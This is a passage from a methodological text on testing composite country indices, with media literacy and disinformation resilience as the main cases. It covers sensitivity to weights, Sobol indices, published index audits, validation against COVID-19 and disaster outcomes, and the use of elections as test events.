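| Denmark | 70.55 (4th) | 77.03 (1st) | 68.92 (5th) | 1–5 |
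| Norway | 70.25 (5th) | 72.88 (3rd) | 67.03 (6th) | 3–6 |
| Estonia | 69.45 (6th) | 67.15 (7th) | 69.09 (4th) | 4–7 |
| Sweden | 68.40 (7th) | 67.76 (6th) | 66.46 (7th) | 6–7 |
| Switzerland | 65.95 (8th) | 65.78 (9th) | 64.62 (8th) | 8–9 |
| *Netherlands, corrected* | 65.25 (8th) | 69.07 (5th) | 62.14 (9th) | 5–9 |

Denmark leads Europe only when the weights are equal. Its lead is then clear, because it scores so well on trust and e-participation, but it is fifth when education counts for more. Ireland leads under the other two sets of weights. Finland, which the Open Society Institute – Sofia reports as having lost first place, has the steadiest position near the top, coming second under all three sets of weights once the Dutch figures are corrected.

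Small gaps in the first column mean very little, even if everyone accepts the weights. Rounding in the annex could shift a total by up to half a point, but the errors in eight indicators mostly cancel out, so the typical shift is about 0.13 points. If Denmark's trust figure came from 1,000 interviews, sampling error would typically move its total by about 0.15 points, which is the whole gap between Denmark and Finland.

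The top and bottom groups depend less on the method than individual ranks do. With the annex's data, the same seven countries fill the top seven places in every column. With the corrected data, all of them except the Netherlands stay in the top seven. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Albania, North Macedonia and Kosovo are the bottom five under all three sets of weights, but their order depends on the weights. Kosovo is last under the published weights, while under equal weights it scores best of the five and Georgia is last.

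Some countries rank above others whatever the pillar weights. Denmark scores higher than Switzerland and 31 other countries on all four pillars, so no set of weights can put any of them ahead of it. The eight exceptions are the other six countries in the top seven, the United Kingdom (which is ahead on education) and Ukraine (which is ahead on e-participation). Denmark therefore cannot fall below ninth place. Finding such pairs requires no simulation, and a compiler could publish a list of them next to the ranking.

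Changing the method can't reveal a copying error, because every version of the method uses the same wrong figures. Before the Dutch row was corrected, someone who tested only the weights would have reported that the Netherlands ranks between second and fifth, but with the right data it ranks between fifth and ninth.

### Finding the choices that matter

Once a compiler knows that the ranks move, she will want to know which of her choices move them. Changing one choice at a time misses cases where the effect of one choice depends on another. Sobol indices account for these cases by dividing the variance in a result among the choices and their combinations. The compiler first picks a result, *Y*, such as one country's rank, the gap between two countries, or the average number of places countries move. For each choice *X*, she then calculates two numbers.

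**first-order index = V[E(Y | X)] ÷ V(Y)**

**total index = E[V(Y | all choices except X)] ÷ V(Y)**

Here V is a variance, E is an average and the vertical bar means "given". The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the compiler fixed that one choice and left the others free to vary. Its formula is the same as the correlation ratio's, but applied to the compiler's choices instead of the indicators. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if she fixed every other choice and varied only that one. It also includes interactions (effects that depend on a combination of choices), so it is never smaller than the first-order index.

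A small case can be worked by hand. Take Denmark's lead over Ireland as the result, and suppose that a compiler is unsure about three things:

- **Pillar weights:** the published weights or equal weights.
- **Ireland's trust score:** the printed 83, which looks copied from Sweden, or the United Kingdom's 59.
- **Press freedom:** both ratings, or only the current one from Reporters Without Borders.

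That gives eight possible methods. The table shows Denmark's lead in points under each, and a negative number means that Ireland is ahead.

| Ireland's trust score | Press freedom ratings | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | Both | −0.5 | 4.2 |
| 83 | Current one only | −2.1 | 3.2 |
| 59 | Both | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| 59 | Current one only | 0.3 | 9.2 |

Across the eight methods, the lead averages 3.3 points and has a variance of 17.1. It averages −0.1 with the published weights and 6.7 with equal weights, and these two averages have a variance of 11.4. The first-order index for the weights is therefore 11.4 ÷ 17.1 = 0.67. For the total index, the compiler calculates the variance within each row, where only the weights differ, and averages the four results. The average is 12.3, so the total index is 12.3 ÷ 17.1 = 0.72.

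| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar weights | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Ireland's trust score | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Press freedom ratings | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.95, so about 5% of the variance comes from interactions, nearly all of it from the interaction between the weights and the trust score. Replacing Ireland's trust score of 83 with 59 lowers its overall score by 2.4 points under the published weights but by 6 points under equal weights, because trust then counts for more.

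A compiler can use these numbers to decide where to spend her time. The total sensitivity index for the choice of press freedom ratings is so low that either option will do for this comparison, although the choice matters a great deal for North Macedonia. The weights are a matter of judgment, but a survey could measure Ireland's trust score, which would remove about a quarter of the variance.

Like rank intervals, Sobol indices depend on which alternatives the compiler included. If the alternative to the published weights is the education-heavy set instead of equal weights, the first-order index for the weights falls from 0.67 to 0.24, and the one for Ireland's trust score rises to 0.58. The trust score's share rises because the weights vary less, which reduces the total variance, but its effect in points has not grown. The claim that "weights explain 67% of the uncertainty" is therefore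 hard to interpret without a list of the weights the compiler tried.

When there are more choices, or when weights can take any value, a computer estimates the sensitivity indices from random draws. A common scheme recalculates the country index N(k + 2) times, where N is the number of draws and k is the number of choices, so 1,000 draws and six choices require 8,000 recalculations. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds for an index of 41 countries and eight indicators, so computing time is not a good reason to omit the analysis.

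### What audits of published indices have found

The best-documented audits are of the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes every year. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has audited it for 15 years in a row. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) tested the 2025 edition, which covers 139 economies and has 78 indicators in seven pillars.

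Across 5,000 runs, the test varied the pillar weights, the treatment of missing data and the type of average. The five pillars that measure inputs to innovation make up half of the index, and each could have between 10% and 30% of that half. The two output pillars could each have between 40% and 60% of the other half. Each run either left out missing data or filled them in using one of two statistical methods, then combined the pillar scores using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

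All the published ranks fell within the 90% intervals. For 85 of the 139 economies, the interval was less than 10 places wide. For seven it was more than 20 places wide, and Lagüera González and colleagues advise readers not to take those ranks at face value. Brunei, officially 88th, had the widest interval at 33 places, followed by the Seychelles with 29 and Madagascar with 26. Many of the economies with unstable ranks are missing a lot of data.

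Rank intervals in WIPO's Global Innovation Index are much narrower than they were before it tightened its rules on missing data in 2016, when more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. Since then, an economy has needed data for at least 66% of the input indicators and 66% of the output indicators to be ranked. A compiler of a resilience index could set a similar rule, although it might exclude the countries a donor most wants to know about.

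The 2025 audit also contains a mistake like the one in the Media Literacy Index. Its conclusion names five economies with unstable ranks, including Qatar and Iran, and says 81% of economies moved fewer than three places from their median rank. The results section gives a different list of seven unstable economies and a figure of 73%. The five names and the 81% match WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024), so someone probably carried over the old text. A reader who looked only at the conclusion would think the ranking was more stable than it was.

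The JRC's auditors also help to design the index. In 2012 they and WIPO's team decided how to use weights, and WIPO adopted some of their suggestions before it calculated the 2025 ranking. This probably makes the index better, but the JRC is then partly checking its own advice. A compiler who wants a tougher test could publish her data and code and invite critics to choose which alternative methods to test.

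*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a "pre-audit" of its ranking of how 135 countries govern AI, which compares 47 versions of the method. Forty-two of them combine one of seven ways of scaling the indicators with one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. The other five use only each country's rank on each indicator or pillar and ignore the size of the gaps between countries.

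The top and bottom of the ranking are very stable. Norway is first and South Sudan last in every version that counts towards the printed intervals. The middle is much less so:

| Country | Published rank | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5–13 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

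China's published rank is close to the top of its interval, so most of the alternative methods would have ranked it lower. South Africa's is close to the bottom, so most would have ranked it higher. Neither pattern suggests bias, but both countries would have good reason to ask about the method.

The intervals would be wider if they covered all 47 versions. They use only 15, all with arithmetic means and simple linear scaling, and leave out each country's best and worst rank. Yet Adeleke and colleagues found that geometric means changed the ranking more than any other choice, especially with equal weights. Many countries score zero on several indicators because AI policy is so new, and zeros pull a geometric mean down sharply. That is a reasonable argument for preferring an arithmetic mean in the index, but a weaker one for leaving geometric means out of the intervals. Readers who think that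 a strong policy on paper can't make up for an absent civil society will want to see how a geometric mean changes the ranking. Adeleke and colleagues do explain what they left out and why, so readers can allow for it.

The researchers also removed each indicator in turn to see how the ranks changed. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, moving countries by 34 places in total. That averages a quarter of a place for each of the 135 countries, so no single indicator decides this ranking.

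A simple test can be enough to support a modest claim. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) built a Composite Power Index to compare how much power governments get from laws against false information. A power to order corrections counts for 1 point, removal of content for 2, fines for 3 and imprisonment for 5, with another point for the law's coverage. They then recalculated the index, giving every item equal weight. In both versions, the Asia-Pacific and African groups had the highest average scores, and the group of Western European and similar countries had the lowest.

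Changing the weights can still reverse the order of two countries. Suppose one country's law includes imprisonment but no other power, while another's allows corrections and removals. Counting the point each gets for coverage, the first scores 6 and the second 4 with the original weights, but they score 2 and 3 with equal weights. Abbas and colleagues accept that individual scores may change and advise against treating the index as a precise ranking. Testing one alternative set of weights would not be enough to support a ranking of countries, but it lends some support to their claim about regions.

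### When a change of method looks like a change in the world

The alternative methods discussed so far all apply to a single edition of the index. If compilers change the method between editions, readers may mistake the resulting shift in a country's rank for a real change in the country.

Ukraine's national media literacy index, which is separate from the European one, is a clear example. Detector Media, a Ukrainian non-profit that monitors the press, has surveyed adults for it since 2020. The share of people scoring in the high group fell from 31% in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, to 9% of 1,612 people in December 2025. A newspaper could easily report that Ukrainians had lost most of their ability to resist propaganda during the war.

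The score probably fell mainly because the formula changed. Detector Media added indicators on the perception and use of AI in the two latest surveys, and these lowered both the digital skills score and the overall score. It attributes the fall largely to such changes, and partly to people getting used to wartime media and tiring of distressing news. Some individual answers improved. For example, the share of people who say they look for references to sources to detect disinformation rose from 30% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. These answers are self-reported and have the usual faults of such data, but they don't suggest a collapse.

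Detector Media had a good reason to add the AI questions, since an index without them would soon have been out of date. The way to avoid confusion is to score the new survey twice, once with the old formula and once with the new one. The change between editions then splits into two parts:

**total change = change under the old formula + effect of switching formulas**

Suppose the old formula, applied to the 2025 answers, would have put 24% of Ukrainians in the high group. Then 7 points of the 22-point fall would come from changes in people's answers and 15 from the new formula. The compiler can't apply the new formula to the 2022 answers, because nobody asked people about AI that year. She should therefore keep the old questions for at least one more edition, just as she would keep some of the old clips in a detection test.

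The new questions may also affect how later changes in the index should be interpreted. The share of Ukrainians using AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. If using AI raises a person's score, the index could recover over the next few years even if people get no better at judging what a chatbot tells them.

International indices have the same problem, and a change in method can favour some regions. In 2025 the Global Innovation Index changed its source for venture capital data and began to count patents by where the inventor lives instead of by the first-named applicant. It also replaced the share of firms that train their staff with a measure of how young the population is. According to Lagüera González and colleagues, this measure correlates at −0.76 with the overall index and in effect gives African countries a bonus. A country with a young population could have risen in the 2025 ranking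 without any change in its laboratories or firms.

WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) warns, in a note to a chart of the top 15 countries since 2021, that such changes may affect comparisons between years. The same warning applies to WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026), which adds another indicator, on foreign investment in research and high technology.

Lagüera González and colleagues say that readers should also consider the rank intervals before concluding that a country has risen or fallen. This is sensible, but comparing two intervals can be too cautious. Suppose a country's interval runs from 20th to 30th one year and from 17th to 27th the next. The intervals largely overlap, yet the country may have risen three places under every method. A better test is to apply each randomly drawn method to both years and report an interval for the change in rank. To do this, the compiler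 has to recalculate the earlier edition from its raw data, so she should archive that data along with the scores.

### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

An index that ranked countries by income per head alone would pass nearly all these tests, even though it would measure wealth instead of resilience to manipulation. With only one indicator, there would be no weights to vary and no choice between adding and multiplying, so every country's interval would cover a single rank.

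Indices with many indicators can be stable for a similar reason. In the Global Innovation Index, a single statistical dimension accounts for 80% of the variance in the five input pillars, so countries that score well on one pillar tend to score well on all of them. Changing the weights therefore can't change the ranking much. Similar correlations help keep the top and bottom of the Media Literacy Index stable, regardless of how hard people in those countries are to deceive.

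For this reason, Lagüera González and colleagues call statistical soundness a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. But trying to make a ranking more stable can also do harm. They advise WIPO to treat its measure of young populations as background information rather than a core part of the index, because its negative correlation with the other indicators makes the ranking more sensitive to the weights. They stress that this advice is purely statistical and that the measure may be important for other reasons.

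Someone building a resilience index could get the same advice about a persuasion test whose results did not match the other indicators. Dropping the test would make the ranking more stable, but it would also remove the only indicator that measures whether anyone was persuaded.

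## Checking the index against what happened

To find out whether a stable ranking is also right, a compiler has to compare it with independently measured outcomes in the ranked countries. Outcome validity is the degree to which an index agrees with or predicts such outcomes. Compilers rarely check it. One of the best-documented checks happened by accident, when a pandemic began within months of the release of a pandemic preparedness index.

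### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Its 37 indicators fall into six categories and cover subjects from laboratories to political stability. Its makers include the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The first edition came out in October 2019 and ranked the United States first.

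The index did poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 deaths. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. Countries with higher preparedness scores had, if anything, slightly more deaths.

The result changed when the correlation was measured later. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, using the same countries and the same index throughout. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52, again in the wrong direction. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would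 have hoped.

The early studies also had trouble with the death counts themselves. A country with good laboratories finds and records more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness can raise the official toll. Rich countries also have more old people, who were far more likely to die if infected. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both distortions for 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Then they calculated:

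**comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ COVID-19 deaths expected at American death rates for each age group**

Suppose two countries each had 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the older country would have had 25,000 and the younger one 5,000. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.8 and 4, so the younger country did five times worse given the ages of its people.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per head was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. With income held constant, each five-point increase in the index was associated with a 0.21 decrease in the age-adjusted mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparation reduces deaths in a pandemic.

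That conclusion depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the link using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, but it disappeared when they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. The estimates differ most for countries with low scores, where the IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, but a model that predicts deaths from a country's general characteristics could itself produce a link with an index that uses similar characteristics. Three of the eight authors work at NTI, which is another reason for an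 independent team to repeat the analysis.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how each correction changes the result. With income held constant, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths in the first 300 days. After correcting for incomplete records, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, with 10% fewer. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

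Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME estimates and adjusted for age and under-reporting, but they reached a different conclusion. Across 177 countries, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the share of people who caught the virus or the share of infected people who died. Their analysis also adjusted for factors governments can do little about in the short run, such as altitude, season and income.

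Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people to at least the Danish level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. Trust in others is also an indicator in the Media Literacy Index, but its link with infections does not show that trusting people are harder to manipulate.

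The table sets out how the verdict changed with the outcome.

| Outcome | What went with a higher index score |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million, up to July 2020 | Slightly more deaths (r = 0.31) |
| Excess deaths per head, 2020–21 (IHME) | No clear difference (r = 0.11) |
| Excess deaths adjusted for age (IHME) | Fewer deaths (r = −0.39) |
| Excess deaths adjusted for age and income (WHO or *The Economist*) | No clear difference |
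| Infections per head, and deaths per infection (IHME) | No clear difference |

Someone could defend or attack the index by choosing a respectable outcome to test it against that suits their case. Naming the outcome before anyone has the results helps prevent this.

National wealth also makes it harder to check the index against outcomes. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies also scored higher, averaging 58 points against 47 for emerging economies. When Jang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. They suggest that the index works better as a sign of a country's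 general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among countries at a similar level of development.

According to PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. This is probably because islands can close their borders regardless of how good their laboratories are. A rare language may have given some populations similar protection against foreign propaganda before AI made translation cheap.

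In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness, a single component of the index, correlated more strongly with age-adjusted deaths (−0.60) than the whole index did (−0.39). The correlation for the outbreak detection category was only −0.25. The United States ranked first overall, but 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths and 30th on the category that covers political and social risks. A compiler should therefore check whether the composite predicts better than its best component. If it does not, the other indicators may be adding noise.

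Ledesma and colleagues also write that the index's measures were "not intended to serve as a predictive model" of how countries respond in a crisis. The Open Society Institute – Sofia makes similarly modest claims about its own index. This caution is reasonable, but a compiler who uses it to dismiss bad results cannot then treat good results as proof that the index works.

### Five disaster indices and three outcomes

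The health studies mostly tested one index or a few related ones. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) applied the same test to five American indices. Three measure resilience and two measure vulnerability, mostly from government statistics.

| Index | Type | Inputs | Places scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | Resilience | 36 measures in five categories | 736 counties in the Southeast |
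| Community Disaster Resilience Index | Resilience | 75 measures, by type of resource and phase of a disaster | 144 counties on or near the Gulf Coast |
| Resilience Capacity Index | Resilience | 12 measures in three categories | 361 metropolitan areas |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | Vulnerability | 42 variables reduced to 11 factors | Counties across the country |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Vulnerability | 15 census variables in four categories | Census tracts, which are smaller than counties |

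The indices draw on similar statistics, but their results differ from place to place. Bakkensen and colleagues compared the indices with property losses, deaths and official disaster declarations in the southeastern states. Each observation was one county in one event, so a county hit by three storms could supply three observations.

Four of the five indices explained property losses as their theory predicted, three explained deaths, and two explained disaster declarations, so at most two passed all three tests. A county official trying to save lives might need a different index from one trying to limit property losses, although all five are meant to measure the same general quality.

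Declarations may be the hardest to explain because they are partly political. A state's governor normally has to ask for one and the president has to approve it. The paper that introduced SoVI had already compared its scores with the frequency of declarations and found a weak correlation in the wrong direction, with fewer declarations in more vulnerable counties. The index could be at fault, or poor counties could have property that is worth less and fewer staff to document the damage. Official findings of election interference have the same weakness, because they depend on investigators and politicians as well as on the attack.

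The design is a good template for testing indices of information resilience. An analyst could take several published indices, choose three or four outcomes and treat each country in each manipulation campaign as one observation. Ten campaigns that each reached 15 countries would give 150 observations instead of 15. These would provide less information than observations from 150 separate countries, because a country's results in two campaigns are likely to be similar, but they would show whether an index fails in every campaign or only against one kind of attack. Bakkensen and colleagues also urge compilers to state what their index is for and to structure it so that others can test it against that aim.

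Only one of the five indices, the Community Disaster Resilience Index, was thoroughly tested by its own creators. They compared it with damage and deaths, and it performed as they expected on everything except the probability that a disaster would kill anyone. The shared test is more useful for choosing between indices, because its outcomes weren't picked by an index's creators to suit their own index.

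### Tests of the framework for information resilience

The framework that Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst built for 18 democracies has been tested empirically more than most measures of resilience to disinformation. Humprecht and colleagues later surveyed people in six countries on whether they share disinformation. *Beyond online disinformation* (Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, 2024) summarises the results as showing that the factors that make people resilient depend greatly on the national context. This is a problem for any index that uses one set of weights for all countries, because the same indicator may deserve a large weight in one country and almost none in another.

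In *Complicating the resilience model*, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) tested the framework with a February 2021 survey in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. The framework implies that watching public broadcasters builds resilience, but they found no such effect in the short term. Social media use and left–right ideology better explained people's awareness of misinformation, their exposure to it and their reactions. They also suggest that researchers focus less on the United States as a case of unusually low resilience and more on the United Kingdom as an unusually high one.

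A survey like this can compare thousands of people but only four countries. The United Kingdom differs from the other three in its broadcasters, newspapers, electoral system and much else, and four countries are too few to show which difference matters. The finding on public broadcasters is also about individual viewers, and a strong public broadcaster might still protect people who never watch it, for example by forcing other channels to check their stories.

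The order of countries also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Generational Differences in Digital Resilience in Four Countries*, Boulianne (2026) found that Americans used fact-checking sites more, which she attributes to the number of such sites that cover American affairs. French respondents were more likely to verify suspicious information, and Canadians stood out for rarely reporting misinformation to platforms. An index would therefore favour the United States if it were validated against the use of fact-checking sites, and France if it were validated against verifying suspicious information.

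*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (2025) extends the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The original framework treats trust in the news as a strength. Poland had the highest trust of the four, although its government had taken control of the public broadcaster. The paper therefore adds measures of civil society and media capture (political control over news outlets), and lets the effect of trust vary with the degree of capture. With these additions, Poland and Hungary move into a separate cluster, and Hungary has the lowest resilience of the 20 European countries analysed.

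The new model explains 95% of the variation between countries in exposure to disinformation, up from 86%, but it uses ten explanatory terms for 20 countries. Ten columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 53% (10 ÷ 19) of the variation in an unrelated outcome. A standard correction for the number of terms lowers the 95% to 89%, so the fit is probably not all luck. But the researchers chose the additions after seeing where the old framework went wrong, and they tested them on the same countries. Predicting the results for other countries, such as Romania and Bulgaria, would be a harder test.

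A bigger problem is that the outcome is measured by how much disinformation people say they encounter, which the paper calls a potentially unreliable proxy for the true amount. People can report only the false stories they recognise, so a population that was completely deceived could seem to have met no disinformation at all.

The paper's own results may contain an example. It concludes that high trust combined with captured media goes with more exposure, but the printed coefficients suggest otherwise. On the capture index, a higher score means freer media. If all the variables are in standard deviations, the effect of one more unit of media trust on reported exposure is:

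**−0.302 + 0.365 × media freedom**

Where media freedom is one standard deviation above average, the association between trust and reported exposure is close to zero (0.06). Where media freedom is one standard deviation below average, the association is −0.67, so higher trust goes with much less reported exposure. One explanation is that people who trust a captured broadcaster do not notice when it misleads them. A compiler who validated an index against reported exposure could therefore give higher scores to countries where people trust propaganda.

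### The Media Literacy Index's own comparisons

The Media Literacy Index 2026 includes two comparisons with opinion surveys. In the first, the Open Society Institute – Sofia compares the scores with the share of people in each country who see Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own security. High-scoring countries such as Denmark, Finland and Estonia tend to be more concerned. Among low-scoring countries, concern is low in Serbia, Montenegro and Cyprus but high in Albania, Kosovo and Georgia. The institute does not give a correlation coefficient.

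Concern about Russia depends on where a country is and what has happened to it, so it is not a measure of manipulation. Georgia fought a war with Russia in 2008, and Russia still occupies part of its territory, so Georgians have reasons for concern that are unrelated to media literacy. Someone in Portugal could judge, on good evidence, that the threat to Portugal is smaller. Manipulation can also increase concern. A population that panicked over a forged video of Russian troops at the border would look more resilient on this measure.

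The second comparison is with news avoidance, the share of people who say they sometimes or often avoid the news. Bulgaria has the highest rate at 63%, followed by Turkey, Greece and Croatia, while the rate in several of the top-ranked countries is about 30% or less. Avoiding the news may leave people ill-informed, but it also keeps them away from false reports, and it may be sensible where politicians control the main channels. The institute suggests people may be reacting to controlled media and falling quality. Since press freedom makes up 40% of the index, the comparison may show little more than that people avoid news that is controlled or poor.

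The OECD's Truth Quest comes closer to measuring a real outcome. Switzerland did poorly on it, which is a warning sign for the index, although the test also has faults.

### A procedure for testing the index

The disputes over the health index suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to validate a resilience index:

1. **Fix the prediction.** Before the outcome data exist, the compiler publishes the scores, the outcome, the list of countries and the result that she would count as a failure.
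2. **Use an independent outcome.** Someone else measures it in the same way everywhere, and none of the index's indicators goes into it.
3. **Hold out countries or years.** She develops the index on some of the data and tests it on the rest.
4. **Control for income.** She checks whether the index still predicts the outcome among countries with similar income per head.
5. **Compare it with simpler rivals.** She sets the index against GDP per head alone and against its own best indicator.
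6. **Publish the result**, including a bad one.

The compiler can check the index against a persuasion test only if the index does not already include that test. Otherwise she needs a different outcome, such as fraud losses or belief in false claims that spread after she published the scores.

Holding out data matters most if the compiler uses the outcome to choose the weights. With eight indicators and 41 countries, the best-fitting weights would explain about 20% of the variation in the outcome on average, even if all eight indicators were random numbers. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which would look like success but vanish in countries not used to choose the weights. If there are too few countries to set some aside, the compiler can leave out one country at a time, choose the weights from the other 40 and predict the missing one. Holding out a later year is a stronger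 test, because it also shows whether the index works after the technology has changed.

The usual way to control for income is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the index and the outcome are related once income has explained what it can of both:

**partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²)]**

Here r₁ is the correlation between the index and the outcome, r₂ between income and the outcome, and r₃ between the index and income. Suppose the outcome is resistance to false claims in a test, with r₁ = 0.50, r₂ = 0.45 and r₃ = 0.80. The partial correlation is then 0.14 ÷ 0.54 = 0.26. With 41 countries, its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.53. On its own, the index seemed to predict resistance fairly well, but because this interval includes zero, we can't rule out that the index adds nothing to what income already predicts.

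This control can be too strict. If wealth pays for good schools and the schools teach people to recognise manipulation, adjusting for income removes part of a real effect. A compiler should publish the correlation with and without the adjustment. The comparison with GDP per head is easier to interpret, because it concerns only prediction. If GDP predicts resistance in the held-out countries with an average error of 2.4 points and the index with 2.3, a donor could have used GDP and saved the cost of the index. The index might still help the donor see which conditions are weak in a country, but the test would give no evidence for that use.

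### How little 41 countries can show

Suppose that a compiler follows the whole procedure and finds a correlation of 0.4 between her index and the outcome across 41 countries. To calculate the margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which its error is roughly a bell curve:

**converted value = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]**

A correlation of 0.4 converts to 0.424. The standard error is 1 ÷ √(41 − 3) = 0.162, so the 95% interval runs from 0.106 to 0.742. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about 0.11 to 0.63. The index explains about 1% of the variation between countries at the lower end and about 40% at the upper end, so the compiler can't tell whether her index is nearly useless or impressive.

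Including more countries would narrow the interval, but a margin of 0.1 either way would take about 270 countries, and the world has only about 195. The analysis by Ledesma and colleagues covered 183 countries and had an interval of about −0.51 to −0.26. Persuasion tests are expensive, and if a compiler could afford them in only 15 countries, even a correlation of 0.6 would have an interval from 0.13 to 0.85.

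These intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if each country were independent evidence. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar institutions, languages and scores. If all three resist a campaign, that is weaker evidence than the same result in three unrelated countries. One remedy is to check whether the correlation holds within regions, although each comparison then includes even fewer countries.

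Errors in measuring the outcome have the opposite effect and hide a real relationship. A persuasion test with 1,130 people per group has a standard error of about 0.76 points for each country. If the countries' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.40. A weak result therefore does not prove the index is bad. The compiler should report how noisy the outcome measure is and repeat the test with each new edition, since several modest results in the same direction are more convincing than one.

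### Elections as test events

Governments are likely to judge a resilience index by what happens in elections, which is risky, as two recent cases show. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, had unexpectedly come first, and intelligence documents described a coordinated online campaign in his favour. In September 2025, Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its parliamentary majority despite what the authorities described as a large Russian interference campaign.

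The 2023 edition of the Media Literacy Index, which came out before the elections in Romania and Moldova, gave each country 32 points. If Romania counts as a failure of resilience and Moldova as a success, the index missed a large difference between them. The 2026 edition puts Romania six points ahead, but it came out after both elections, so it cannot count as a prediction.

However, neither election result measures manipulation. A court annulled Romania's vote, and judges elsewhere might have let it stand. Some of Georgescu's voters may have been misled, while others probably liked what he said or wanted to punish the established parties. In Moldova, the governing party's victory shows only that manipulation didn't change who governed, not how many people believed false claims. Counting a pro-European victory as resilience would also turn the index into a measure of how people vote.

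Another problem is that foreign governments choose which elections to attack, whereas hurricanes hit counties regardless of how weak their institutions are. Suppose that people in all 41 countries are equally easy to mislead, and an attacker targets ten countries. Whether the index seems to work then depends only on which ten the attacker picks. If it picks the ten with the lowest scores, incidents will cluster at the bottom of the ranking and the index will seem to work. If it picks rich countries whose foreign policy matters more to it, incidents will cluster near the top and the index will seem to fail, much as the health index did in 2020.

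The first pattern could realistically affect the Media Literacy Index. The Open Society Institute – Sofia notes that countries in the index's bottom two clusters are among the closest to the war in Ukraine and face more Russian disinformation as a result. A simple count of incidents would therefore tend to support the index even if its indicators had no effect on anyone's beliefs. The count also depends on how well each country investigates. A country with skilled investigators will find more campaigns, just as a country with good laboratories found more COVID-19 deaths.

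An analyst can reduce these problems by measuring the attack separately from its effect. Before an election, she could recruit a random panel of voters in each country and record what they believe. During the campaign, she would use platform data to estimate how many people each false claim reached. Afterwards, she would ask the panel about those claims, about true claims that had spread as widely, and about false claims invented for the survey. Belief in the invented claims shows how readily people agree with anything plausible. The change in belief among people who saw a false claim, compared with similar people who did not, is a better measure of susceptibility than any election result. The two groups may still differ, because a campaign may have targeted the people most likely to believe it and exposure was not randomly assigned.

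Romania and Moldova would be a good pair for such a study. Romanian is the main language of both, so some of the same false claims can circulate in both without translation, and an analyst could ask both panels about them in the same words. Moldova also has a large audience for Russian-language media, which the analyst would have to analyse separately.

She would also need to separate persuasion from other kinds of interference. Moldova's authorities reported large-scale vote buying as well as disinformation. People can sell their votes without believing anything false, so the number who refused the money should not count for or against an index of resilience to manipulation.

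## Preventing governments and compilers from gaming the index

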